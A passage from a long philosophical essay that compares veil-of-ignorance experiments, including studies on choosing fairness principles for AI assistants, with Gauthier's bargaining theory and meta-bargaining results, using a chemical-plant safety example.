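Other researchers have repeated the experiment with groups in Poland and South Korea, and the difference principle has generally done badly. In a later American experiment, 470 people ranked four principles of this kind. Only 11% gave first place to making the floor as high as possible, while the principle of setting a floor had an average rank of 1.6, where 1 is the top. About four in ten people ended up in a group that chose a different principle from the one they had first preferred, so discussion didn't simply confirm what people already thought.

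The floor principle is close to the mixed view that Rawls rejected in favour of the difference principle. In his 1995 introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, he accepted that a conception of justice that replaces the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum could also be reasonable.

A group that agrees on the floor principle still has to decide how high the floor should be, which was one of Rawls's complaints about the mixed view. The operator and the residents of the chemical plant could agree unanimously on the principle and still want different specifications.

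### Caution or concern for others

People might want a floor because they fear ending up at the bottom, or because they think nobody should have to live there. In 2010, the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separated these motives by comparing choices behind a veil that affected other people with choices that carried the same risk but affected only the chooser. Participants gave more priority to the worst-off when their choices affected others. Since the risk was the same, the difference must come from concern for others.

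Her participants behind the veil also divided money more equally than people who already knew their position. But very few chose complete equality, and only about 14% behaved as the difference principle requires. Stefan Traub and colleagues found a smaller share, 9%, in 2005.

The economists Shachar Kariv and William Zame argued in a 2008 theoretical paper that people's everyday attitudes towards risk and towards one another determine what they would choose behind the veil. If so, an experimenter who had measured both attitudes could predict the choice without a veil. Schildberg-Hörisch's results fit this view, since both attitudes seem to have affected what people chose.

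The veil doesn't always make people more egalitarian. Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen (2004) asked participants to choose from a small set of income distributions. Participants behind the veil did not always choose the maximin distribution, and they were no more likely to choose it than participants who knew their position. But Anke Gerber and colleagues (2019) found that people wanted more redistribution when they had partial or no information about their social positions than when they had full information.

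### Choosing the greater good

The psychologists' experiments seem at first to support Harsanyi. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six and said whether, for purely selfish reasons, they would want the sixth person pushed. Their chance of living was five in six with the push and one in six without it. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma and approved of pushing more often than people who had skipped the exercise.

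In another experiment, participants decided which charity should receive a real donation of $200. One charity would use it to cure an American of blindness, and the other would help people in India. According to Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020), participants were told they had a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians. People who went through this exercise were more likely to give the money to the charity helping people in India.

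The exercise makes people think about numbers and about other people's situations, and either could have changed their answers. Huang and colleagues tested this with a driverless car that could swerve and kill its passenger or drive on and kill nine pedestrians. One group imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, and the other a nine-in-ten chance. Both groups did the same kind of calculation, but only the first had an equal chance of being each person. That group was more willing to have the car save the pedestrians, and the researchers concluded that impartial thinking produced the effect.

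Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the method to a choice about who should get a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, imagining an equal chance of being either patient made people more willing to give it to the younger one. It also reversed the view of older participants, who had opposed this. This is good evidence that a veil can reduce self-serving bias even when people know who they are.

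### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,508 people, recruited online for five studies, to choose a principle for an AI system. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from separate fields, some much denser than others, and earned a bonus for each tree. The principle determined whether the group's AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or help the players who started with the biggest disadvantage.

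Some participants chose the principle before learning which field they had, and the others chose it knowing their field. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing to help the disadvantaged. A ratio of 2.6 means the odds of choosing this principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil.

| Study | What was different | Participants analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
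| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant difference |

The other players were bots in every study, but only participants in study 4 knew this. Study 5 showed bar charts of the results without describing the principles in words. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for general readers, say that the pattern appeared in all five versions. The results of study 5 don't support this, since the veil made no significant difference to the choice. The sample was small, so the veil may still have had some effect, but the description "most disadvantaged" may have contributed to the pattern in the other studies.

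Weidinger and colleagues also asked why people made their choices. In study 1, answers to a questionnaire on attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness in a written explanation accounted for 51.2%. They conclude that concern for fairness influences these choices more than caution does.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Participants wrote their explanations after choosing, and anyone who had just chosen to help the disadvantaged would naturally call the choice fair. The questionnaire covered risk in general, not risk in this game. Schildberg-Hörisch's comparison is better evidence, because she changed whether the choice affected other people instead of asking participants for their reasons. Study 4 also complicates the fairness explanation, since people still favoured the worst-off when they knew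 the other players were bots.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Huang and colleagues found that the veil leads people to favour the greater total, and Weidinger and colleagues found that it leads them to favour the worst-off. But Huang and colleagues' dilemmas don't force anyone to choose between Harsanyi and Rawls. In the footbridge case, each person either lives or dies, so anyone who wants to live will prefer a five-in-six chance to a one-in-six chance, however cautious they are. Under maximin the two options tie, because the worst outcome is death either way, and the version Rawls preferred breaks the tie in favour of pushing. The same reasoning applies to the driverless car and, if a cure is worth the same to everyone, to the donation.

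The ventilator case doesn't distinguish them either. If the older patient gets the ventilator, someone behind the veil will either die at 25 or live to 80, and if the younger one gets it, they will either die at 65 or live to 80. The second gamble is better whatever their attitude to risk.

Weidinger and colleagues' participants faced a real trade-off, like the one between S1 and S4 at the plant, because the larger total came from helping people who were already better off. A cautious person could therefore both save the five on the track and tell the AI assistant to help the worst-off. The harvesting results count against Harsanyi's prediction, at least if extra trees are worth the same to everyone, but the footbridge results don't count against Rawls's.

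The control groups also differed. Huang and colleagues compared people behind the veil with outside observers, who may be reluctant to push someone or may favour a fellow American. In the harvesting game, the control group knew which principle would pay them more. The veil therefore had different influences to counteract in the two sets of experiments.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The findings may support judging by results instead of following a rule such as first come, first served, but they give no reason to add up gains rather than give priority to the worst-off. Someone who objects to pushing can also reply that the exercise asks only about the chance of surviving, and so leaves out their objection to using a person's death to save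 others.

The harvesting game was also limited because participants could not choose a guaranteed minimum. Most groups preferred one when Frohlich and colleagues offered it, so many people who chose to help the disadvantaged in the harvesting game might have been satisfied with a minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles for AI systems.

### Language models behind a veil

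In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) proposes putting language models through similar tests. Researchers would compare a model's answers when it has no assigned identity, when they tell it that it is, say, rich or poor, and when they tell it that it doesn't know which position it will occupy. In other conditions, they would tell the model it has an equal chance of being each person, or chances based on the size of each group. They would also use invented groups with unfamiliar names, so the model could not rely on associations with real ones.

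Neuman's October draft describes these tests but reports no results. The tests would help show where a model's answers come from. If a model gave priority to the worst-off in every condition, it might only be repeating language that its training rewarded. A model that followed the structure of the problem should change its answers when the odds change. But a language model has no wealth or health to protect, so a veil removes no self-interest. Neuman suggests that this could make a model more like Rawls's parties than a human participant is, though he warns that its training data overrepresents affluent people and English-language writing.

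Existing experiments with groups of models don't use a veil. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that, for all six models tested, identical copies were more willing to approve of breaking a moral norm for the greater good after discussing moral dilemmas for six rounds than a single model was. Researchers have seen a similar shift in human groups, so some of what people decide together behind a veil may come from the discussion rather than the veil.

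### What an experiment can establish

Frohlich and Oppenheimer later argued that laboratory experiments let ethics make cumulative progress. Weidinger and colleagues are more cautious, saying that such evidence can inform a debate about values but cannot settle it. That seems right, because a principle can be popular and still unfair. Experiments also cannot refute Harsanyi's theorems, whose premises are about how a rational and impartial person should choose.

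The experiments also differ from the original position in their stakes and in what participants know about themselves. Rawls's parties choose institutions that will shape their whole lives, while the harvesting game took about 11 minutes in its basic version and paid a bonus of at most £1.50. Losing was never intolerable, so one of Rawls's three conditions for maximin did not hold. Participants also kept their own memories and tastes. Neuman notes that a wealthy person behind an experimental veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy.

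A more serious limitation for safety specifications is that the experimenters usually measure everyone's result in the same unit, such as money, trees or lives. Participants therefore don't have to decide how much of the operator's profit would make up for a risk to a resident's health. Even people who all wanted to protect the worst-off could disagree about which side was worse off.

Experiments are better suited to testing Rawls's claims about psychology, such as his claim that people could keep an agreement to help the worst-off more easily than an agreement to maximise the total. After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new position at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil, and who would now lose by it, kept to their choice, compared with 29% of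 those who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by that.

Among people who had known their position from the start, the figures were 30% and 33%, so choosing behind the veil seems to have made people more committed to helping the worst-off. But the second round was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping to the principle. The veil had no significant effect on whether people kept to their choice in study 4, where they knew they were playing with bots, or in study 5, where the principles had no descriptions.

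## Would bargainers who know who they are accept minimax relative concession?

People behind a veil still need an attitude to risk, and usually a way to compare one life with another. The philosopher David Gauthier dropped the veil in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His parties know who they are and what everyone wants, and each cares only about their own gain. Gauthier argued that such people would all accept the same rule for sharing the benefits of cooperation, and that justice requires this rule. If he is right, people could choose an aggregation rule without first agreeing on a moral premise.

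An earlier paper, *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979), illustrates the problem with several factories that each save money by releasing waste into the air. Each also suffers from the others' pollution, and with suitable payments between them, they would all be better off if they all stopped. No factory gains by stopping alone, so they need an agreement. But many agreements would benefit everyone, and the factories have to settle on one.

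### The baseline

Gauthier measures each party's gain from a baseline, which is roughly what it would have without an agreement. But if the baseline includes whatever a party could seize by force, the strong have little reason to bargain. Gauthier illustrates this with two peoples on separate islands. The Purples are prosperous, the Greens are close to collapse, and the Purples could wipe out the Greens without fear of retaliation. Some Purples argue that they would do so without an agreement, so they have nothing to gain from one. Gauthier thought they would be wrong to wipe out the Greens, but admitted he had no answer to this argument unless something limited the baseline.

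In the 1986 book he supplied a limit called the proviso, adapted from John Locke and Robert Nozick. *Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) quotes its central formulation, which forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. I have worsened your situation if you are worse off than you would have been in my absence. I may therefore refuse to help you, but if I harm you for my own benefit, I must compensate you in full.

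Gauthier wanted the proviso to be rational as well as fair. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains that Gauthier separated what to agree on from whether to keep the agreement. He held that people have no good reason to keep an agreement that builds on a starting point others obtained by force or fraud.

### Claims and concessions

A party's maximum claim is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below their baseline. If the present controller is the baseline at the chemical plant, the operator can claim 40 and the residents 15. No specification gives both sides what they claim, so at least one must concede something. Gauthier measures a concession as a fraction of everything the party could concede:

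$$\text{relative concession} = \frac{\text{claim} - \text{offer}}{\text{claim} - \text{baseline}}$$

The offer is what the party would get under the proposed agreement. A party that gets its whole claim concedes 0, and a party that gets only its baseline concedes 1.

| Specification | Operator's concession | Residents' concession | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| S2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | **0.33** |
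| S3 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| S4 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

Minimax relative concession picks S2, the option whose largest concession is smallest. Each side gives up about a third of what it could have gained.

With two parties, minimax relative concession is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so the parties don't have to compare their utilities. A party's relative concession is 1 minus the fraction of its possible gain that it receives, so minimizing the largest concession also maximizes the smallest fraction. Gauthier used both descriptions and called the second maximin relative benefit.

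The proviso can change the result. Suppose fumes from the plant leave the residents 6 units worse off under the present controller than they would be if the plant did not exist. Their baseline is then 6, even if they would get 0 without an agreement. This rules out S1, which gives them only 2, and the most the operator can now claim is 27. The largest concessions become 0.56 under S2, 0.26 under S3 and 0.44 under S4, so the rule selects S3.

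### Why accept the smallest maximum concession?

Gauthier argues in four steps, which I apply here to the plant:

1. Both parties gain from some agreement, so it is rational for each of them to accept some agreement.
2. Any agreement requires somebody to concede at least a third.
3. If it were irrational for one party to concede a third, it would be irrational for everyone, because what is rational for one person is rational for all. There could then be no agreement, which contradicts the first step.
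4. S2 is available, so nobody has to concede more than a third, and it is irrational to concede more than necessary.

Gauthier asks what people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation if they bargained rationally, and he describes the rule as the outcome of a "meta-bargain" among everyone who has to cooperate with others. He also argues that S2 is fair. On his account, I profit at your expense if I can have my share only because you accept a smaller fraction of your possible gain than anyone needs to accept. Under S3 the residents would profit at the operator's expense, because the operator would get half of its possible gain when both sides could have had about two thirds of theirs.

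The first step seems right, and the second is arithmetic. The third step assumes that whether a concession is rational depends only on its size, measured in Gauthier's way. Other measures are possible. If the parties could compare units and counted concessions in those units, the largest concession would be 13 under both S1 and S2, the same tie that Savage's regret rule produced behind the veil.

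### Three or more parties

Minimax relative concession does not depend on how many people are on each side. If there are nine residents with identical gains, each makes the same concession as one resident would, so the rule still picks S2. The Nash rule would switch to S4, because the product would include the residents' gain nine times. Harsanyi's observer also chose S4 with nine residents. An operator might therefore welcome Gauthier's rule, and the nine residents might reasonably ask why their number makes no difference.

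Equal concessions may also be impossible with three parties. Suppose the operator, the residents and an angling club are considering two new specifications. One gives the operator its whole claim and the residents nothing. The other does the reverse, and the club gets its whole claim under both. If the parties can draw lots, a fair coin toss would have the operator and the residents each concede half and the club nothing. All three could concede the same fraction only by giving up the entire gain. *Minimax* relative concession doesn't require equality, so it can still select the coin toss. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) notes that the rule amounts to maximum equal advantage only under more assumptions than Gauthier originally thought.

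The rule can also fail to reject a wasteful agreement. Suppose a third specification gives each of the three parties half of its claim. Its largest concession is a half, the same as under the coin toss, so the rule treats the two as equally good, even though the coin toss is better for the club and no worse for anyone else. This can't happen with two parties who may draw lots, because they could always trade some of the better-off party's extra gain for a gain to the other. The usual repair is to break ties by comparing the next-largest concession, much as the tie-breaking version of the difference principle compares the next-worst-off person.

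Some of the parties may also do better by leaving the others out. Suppose the three parties could gain 12 units of money together, the operator and the residents could gain 10 without the club, and no other pair could gain anything. If each party claims all 12, the rule gives each 4. The operator and the residents would then prefer to drop the club and take 5 each.

Gauthier has a partial answer, because he does not let people claim benefits they did not help to produce. If we take this to mean that the club can claim only the 2 units it adds, the rule gives the operator and the residents about 5.5 each and the club about 0.9. Nobody now gains by leaving the club out. But the parties have to agree on what each adds, and in a real negotiation they would probably argue about that too.

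### Zeuthen's concessions lead to the Nash rule

In the 1986 book, Gauthier drew on the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen's work on wage bargaining. When two bargainers have made incompatible proposals, each can accept the other's or hold out and risk a breakdown. Zeuthen held that the one willing to run the smaller risk of breakdown should make the next concession.

Suppose the operator proposes S1 and the residents propose S4. The operator can have 15 for certain by accepting S4, or hold out for 40 and risk getting nothing. Holding out is worthwhile only if the risk of a breakdown is below 25/40, or 0.63. The residents can have 2 for certain or hold out for 15, so they would accept a risk of up to 13/15, or 0.87. The operator therefore concedes first.

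So far Zeuthen and Gauthier use the same numbers, since 0.63 and 0.87 are also the relative concessions that each side would make by accepting the other's claim. But the bargaining continues:

| Round | Operator proposes | Residents propose | Operator's greatest acceptable risk | Residents' greatest acceptable risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | S4 | 0.63 | 0.87 | Operator, to S2 |
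| 2 | S2 | S4 | 0.44 | 0.33 | Residents, to S3 |
| 3 | S2 | S3 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Operator, to S3 |

They agree on S3, which is the Nash rule's choice. Harsanyi showed in 1956 that this is no accident. Write $(x_o, x_r)$ for what the operator and the residents would gain under the operator's proposal, and $(y_o, y_r)$ for what they would gain under the residents' proposal. The operator concedes when

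$$\frac{x_o - y_o}{x_o} < \frac{y_r - x_r}{y_r}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad x_o x_r < y_o y_r.$$

The bargainer whose proposal has the smaller product of gains has to concede, so the process ends at the option with the largest product.

The two methods treat abandoned claims differently. Gauthier always measures concessions from the first claim, so the operator's 40 still counts after the operator has given up on S1. Zeuthen's bargainers compare only the proposals still under consideration. The operator could argue that it deserves credit for having come down from 40. That may be a good point about fairness, but it is not obvious why purely self-interested residents should accept it.

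The model shows that Gauthier can't appeal to Zeuthen to support a rule that picks S2. It doesn't prove that the Nash rule is the rational one, because Zeuthen's principle is itself an assumption. Someone who would accept only a small risk might still hold out, hoping the other side will give way first.

Nash's formula and Gauthier's rule can give very different results. Uzan-Milofsky mentions a standard example in which two musicians, Matthew and Luke, must divide their playing time. Matthew plays 93% of the time under Nash's formula and 56% under Gauthier's rule. Uzan-Milofsky connects the more equal result to Gauthier's refusal to let the parties use strategic moves such as threats.

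### What the parties bring to the table

Because the first claims keep their influence, options that nobody will adopt can change which specification Gauthier's rule picks. If S1 were withdrawn, the operator's maximum claim would fall to 27, and the rule would pick S3 instead of S2. The operator therefore gains 7 from having S1 on the list. Anyone who drafts the list of candidate specifications can influence the result, so self-interested parties would have a reason to fight over the list before they discussed concessions.

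The baseline has at least as much influence. Lehning complains that the parties never bargain over the proviso, which gives people rights to their own abilities and the products of their labour before any agreement. In his view, the rest of the theory only works out what this starting point already contains. He suggests that Gauthier should have had two agreements, one on the initial rights and another on how to share the gains. That would fit the title *Morals by Agreement* better, but the first agreement would need its own baseline.

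Gauthier had a second argument for the proviso, which brings back a kind of veil. He imagined an ideal actor who doesn't know which person they are and wants to do as well as possible, and argued that this actor would choose the same proviso and rule as the bargainers. Unlike Rawls's parties, the ideal actor treats natural talents as a legitimate basis for claiming a larger share. Lehning thinks both arguments assume what they are supposed to show. He also notes that, oddly, Gauthier lets the parties bring their unequal talents to the bargaining table but makes them equally skilled at bargaining.

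Uzan-Milofsky makes a related criticism of Gauthier's bargainers, finding them unusually reasonable for people who care only about their own gain. They know one another's preferences, so they cannot bluff. They regard threats as irrational, and they want an agreement so much that they never risk a deadlock. Uzan-Milofsky thinks Gauthier has tacitly assumed that everyone needs the agreement about equally. A company that owns ten other plants may be much less eager to settle than the people who live next to this one. Under Gauthier's rule, that difference matters only if it shows up in the utilities.

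### Do rational people have to reason alike?

The step from "rational for me" to "rational for everyone" is a form of symmetry, the requirement that a rule treat the parties the same if nothing in the bargaining problem distinguishes them. Gauthier needed symmetry to get a single answer, but it is a substantive restriction on what people may do, and it doesn't follow from the assumption that each pursues their own gain.

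Suppose the parties at the plant choose without assuming symmetry. Each side writes down one specification, and they adopt it if the two answers match. Otherwise they keep the present controller. If the operator expects the residents to write S4, it should write S4 too, because 15 is better than nothing. If the residents expect the operator to write S1, they should write S1 and accept 2. The same reasoning applies to S2 and S3, so rational parties could settle on any specification they both expect. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1959 that game theorists should drop symmetry for reasons of this kind. A precedent, or a reputation for stubbornness, can lead both sides to expect an unequal result, and neither is irrational to go along with it.

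Gauthier could answer that ideally rational people would ignore precedents and reputations. That may be true of people who also want to be impartial. But he meant to derive impartiality from self-interest, and he had promised to assume only that rational people maximise expected utility: "I neither need, nor will accept, any stronger premiss."

Philosophers still disagree about whether symmetry needs a moral premise. *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract* offers a way to derive it without one, provided we correctly understand what theorists like Gauthier are asking. Even if the derivation succeeds, it will not settle the choice at the plant, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both satisfy symmetry, yet one picks S3 and the other picks S2.

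### Gauthier's later views

Gauthier spent several years answering critics of *Morals by Agreement*. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he had abandoned several key parts of the theory by 1993 and stopped defending the book, though he still believed that morality could rest on rational agreement.

In a 2013 article looking back on the book, he revised his theory and presented a principle called maximin proportionate gain. It still depends on who gets the smallest proportion of their possible gain. The larger change was in his view of rationality. In 1986 he had said that rational people restrain their pursuit of their own gain when they expect others to do the same. He now said they should aim together at Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the later essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, he calls the orthodox theory of individual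 maximising "mistaken" and wants to replace it with one based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation.

This makes it easier to explain why people would keep their agreements, but it gives up the 1979 promise. An operator who accepts only the orthodox theory can reject the new starting point without contradicting itself. Pareto-optimality doesn't select a specification at the plant either, because all four are Pareto-optimal. Even if the operator and the residents both became cooperators of the kind Gauthier describes, they would still need a separate reason to prefer S2 to S3.

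## What happens when the parties bargain over the bargaining rule?

The operator has a reason to argue for Gauthier's rule, which picks S2 at the chemical plant, and the residents have a reason to argue for the Nash rule, which picks S3. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), the game theorist Eric van Damme treated this kind of argument as a negotiation of its own. He designed a game in which each party names a bargaining rule. Economists call this meta-bargaining.

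### Van Damme's game

The game runs in rounds:

1. Each party names a rule and has to keep to it.
2. The parties apply both rules to the set of possible agreements. If the results are the same, they adopt that agreement.
3. If the results differ, the parties look at what each of them would get under its own rule, and strike out every agreement that gives either of them more than that.
4. They apply the same two rules to whatever is left, and continue until the results meet.

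We can assume that the parties fall back on the disagreement point if the results never meet.

Suppose Anna and Ben have two litres of water to share, Ben can carry only one, and each person's utility is the number of litres they get. If *x* is Anna's share and *y* is Ben's, then *y* is at most 1 and *x* + *y* is at most 2. The Nash rule picks (1, 1), the split with the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which is Gauthier's rule when there are two parties, divides the water in proportion to the most each person could get. Anna could get 2 and Ben only 1, so she gets twice as much as he does, which is (4/3, 2/3).

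Anna names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ben names the Nash rule. Their results differ, so they strike out every split that gives Anna more than 4/3. The most Anna can now get is 4/3, and Ben can still get 1, so her rule divides the water in the ratio 4/3 to 1 and gives her 8/7. The game goes on like this:

| Round | Most Anna can still get | Anna's share under her rule | Ben's share under his rule |
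|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 8/7 | 1 |
| 3 | 8/7 | 16/15 | 1 |
| 4 | 16/15 | 32/31 | 1 |

If the most Anna can still get is *a*, her next claim is 2*a*/(*a* + 1), which is smaller than *a* but greater than 1. In the limit they get a litre each, which is what Ben's rule gave in the first round.

Ben's result stays at (1, 1) because the Nash rule picks the split with the largest product. Striking out other splits can't give any remaining split a larger product than (1, 1), and Anna's claim never falls low enough to strike out (1, 1) itself. Anna's result moves because her rule depends on the most that each party could get, and every cut lowers the most that she could get.

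With these two rules to choose from, the shares for Anna and Ben are:

| | Ben names Kalai–Smorodinsky | Ben names Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna names Kalai–Smorodinsky** | (4/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| **Anna names Nash** | (1, 2/3) | (1, 1) |

Ben does better with the Nash rule whatever Anna names. Once he has named it, Anna gets 1 either way.

The parties in the plant example agree faster. The operator names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives it 27, and the residents name the Nash rule, which gives them 14. The cut removes S1, which gives the operator more than 27, and S4, which gives the residents more than 14. Of the two remaining options, S2 gives the residents 71% of the most they can still gain, and S3 gives the operator 74% of the most it can still gain. The operator's rule therefore switches to S3, and the parties agree. If they could draw lots, the operator's claim would fall more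 gradually, from 26.9 to 24.3 to 23.2, towards the 22.25 it gets under the Nash rule.

### The theorem

Van Damme did not let the parties name just any rule. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* admits rules that meet four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the rule never picks an agreement if another would be better for one party and no worse for the other.
- **Symmetry:** the rule treats the parties alike when nothing in the problem distinguishes them.
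- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit of one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- **Risk sensitivity:** if one party becomes more averse to risk, the other does at least as well as before.

The last condition reflects the idea that a cautious person fears a breakdown more and so settles for less. Suppose two people who are neutral to risk divide £100. Efficiency and symmetry give them £50 each. If one of them becomes cautious, so that their utility is the square root of the money they get, the other's share rises to about £67 under the Nash rule and about £62 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The idea fits less well when the agreement itself is risky. A cautious resident may need better terms before accepting a specification that could leave them worse off than they are under the present controller, and most safety specifications carry some of that risk.

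Scale invariance excludes the utilitarian rule, which the operator favours, and the maximin rule, which the residents favour. If lotteries are available, the four conditions guarantee each side at the plant at least half of its maximum gain. Half is 20 for the operator and 7.5 for the residents, so no admissible rule picks S1 or S4. Van Damme also proved that the results of the admissible rules form an unbroken range.

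A pair of rules is an equilibrium if neither party could get more by naming a different rule while the other kept its own. The theorem is that, among admissible rules, only the Nash rule gives an equilibrium in every bargaining problem when both parties name it.

The Nash rule has this property. Suppose Ben names it. If Anna's claim drops below her share under the Nash rule, the cut keeps her below that share for the rest of the game. If her claim never drops that far, the Nash agreement is never struck out, so Ben's rule returns it in every round and the two rules' results can meet only there. Either way, she gets no more than she would by naming the Nash rule too.

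It is harder to show that every other rule lacks the property. Any other rule gives one party less than the Nash rule would in some problem. That party can switch to the Nash rule, but this helps only if the other party's claim then comes down, which risk sensitivity ensures.

In the water example, Anna can get at most 4/3 after the first cut. Suppose she has named any admissible rule. Scale invariance lets us divide her utilities by 4/3, so her best remaining split becomes (1, 2/3) and Ben's becomes (3/4, 1). In a symmetric problem where the two best splits are (1, 2/3) and (2/3, 1), with lotteries between them, efficiency and symmetry require (5/6, 5/6). Making Anna more cautious turns this symmetric problem into the real one, since an outcome that was worth 2/3 to her is now worth 3/4 and her best outcome is still worth 1. By risk sensitivity, Ben must then get at least 5/6, which leaves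 Anna at most 7/6 in her original units.

So her claim, which exceeded 1 litre by 1/3, can now exceed it by at most 1/6. By the same comparison, the excess at least halves in each later round, so no admissible rule lets Anna keep more than a litre while Ben names the Nash rule. If both had named the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ben would have had 2/3 of a litre and could have raised this to 1 by switching to the Nash rule.

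### Wasted water and excluded rules

In one cell of the table of shares above, Anna names the Nash rule and Ben names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so they claim 1 litre and 2/3 of a litre, and a third of a litre goes to nobody. The same mistake would be worse at the plant, where the operator would claim 20 and the residents 10. No specification fits under both limits, so without lotteries the parties would keep the present controller.

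Two selfish parties would never each name the rule that suits the other. But people can also name a rule because they believe in it, and a group of principled people shouldn't end up with less than a group of selfish ones. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) identified this inefficiency and modified the mechanism so that it keeps van Damme's conclusions and has some further desirable properties.

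One obvious way to share what is left over is to take (1, 2/3) as a new disagreement point and apply both rules again. Both rules then split the remaining third equally, so Anna ends up with 7/6 and Ben with 5/6. The Nash rule is still an equilibrium under this procedure. If Ben names it and Anna claims too little, she can recover some of the difference, but she can't get more than her Nash share because Ben already has all of his.

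In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) propose the Minimal Agreement Procedure. It improves the disagreement point in each round, instead of striking out the parties' excessive claims, and stops when no further joint gain is possible.

The limit on which rules the parties may name is a bigger worry. Suppose the operator could name the utilitarian rule and the residents the maximin rule. They would claim 40 and 15, the most each could get, so there would be nothing to strike out and the game would make no progress. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a different meta-bargaining game in which the parties may name any rule. It also supports the Nash rule, and it works for any number of parties.

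If nine residents each have a seat, the Nash rule still picks S4 instead of S3, so the parties would have to settle who has a seat before they started to play.

### Mechanisms with other winners

Van Damme's result is a weaker argument for the Nash rule because it depends on how the parties bargain over rules. The economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism, and according to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that is optimal in van Damme's sense under the modified version. Chun's version wastes some of the possible gains, but the paper gives a corrected version that still selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

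An auction illustrates how a procedure can favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The operator and the residents each bid a probability of breakdown, and the lower bidder proposes an agreement. The other side can accept it or gamble. If it gambles, negotiations break down with the probability that the winner bid, and otherwise it gets its best outcome. Suppose the operator bids 40%. The residents can bid 39%, offer the operator 24.4, which is 61% of 40, and keep about 11.5 for themselves. They would have got only 9 if they had let the operator win. Each side has a reason to undercut the other until the bids reach about a third. Each then gets about two thirds of its best outcome, as it would under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The auction has this result because a side that refuses an offer gambles on its best possible outcome, so that outcome affects the agreement throughout. In van Damme's game,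 the cuts remove it.

In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), Naeve-Steinweg repairs both van Damme's and Chun's mechanisms. She also modifies Chun's mechanism in another way, so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every problem.

*The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) leads to yet another outcome, the discrete Raiffa solution, named after the game theorist Howard Raiffa. The parties bargain step by step, and each party's best move, whatever the other does, is to name the rule that gives it everything. To find the solution, we take the best outcome for each party when the other gains nothing, and average the two. The average becomes the new disagreement point, and we repeat the step until nothing is left to gain. With the water, the first average is (1, 1/2) and the second is (5/4, 3/4), where the process stops.

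At the plant, if the parties can draw lots, these mechanisms would give the following gains:

| Mechanism | Rule that wins | Operator | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's, Naeve-Steinweg's efficient version and Trockel's | Nash | 22.3 | 12.7 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's averaging mechanism | Discrete Raiffa | 25.6 | 10.8 |
| Chun's and its efficient version | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 26.9 | 10.1 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's egalitarian variant of Chun's | Egalitarian | 15 | 15 |

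The same author can support rival rules in this way. Trockel's *Unique Nash Implementation for a Class of Bargaining Solutions* describes a method for constructing games with a single equilibrium, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is among the rules it can support.

Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, propose a mechanism called Unanimous-Concession. They treat the rules as the parties' notions of fairness, and in their example the Nash rule emerges when the two parties hold what they call dual egalitarian criteria. This support for the Nash rule differs from van Damme's because the rule is a settlement between other views of fairness, and neither party has to propose it.

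### An arbitrator who ranks rules

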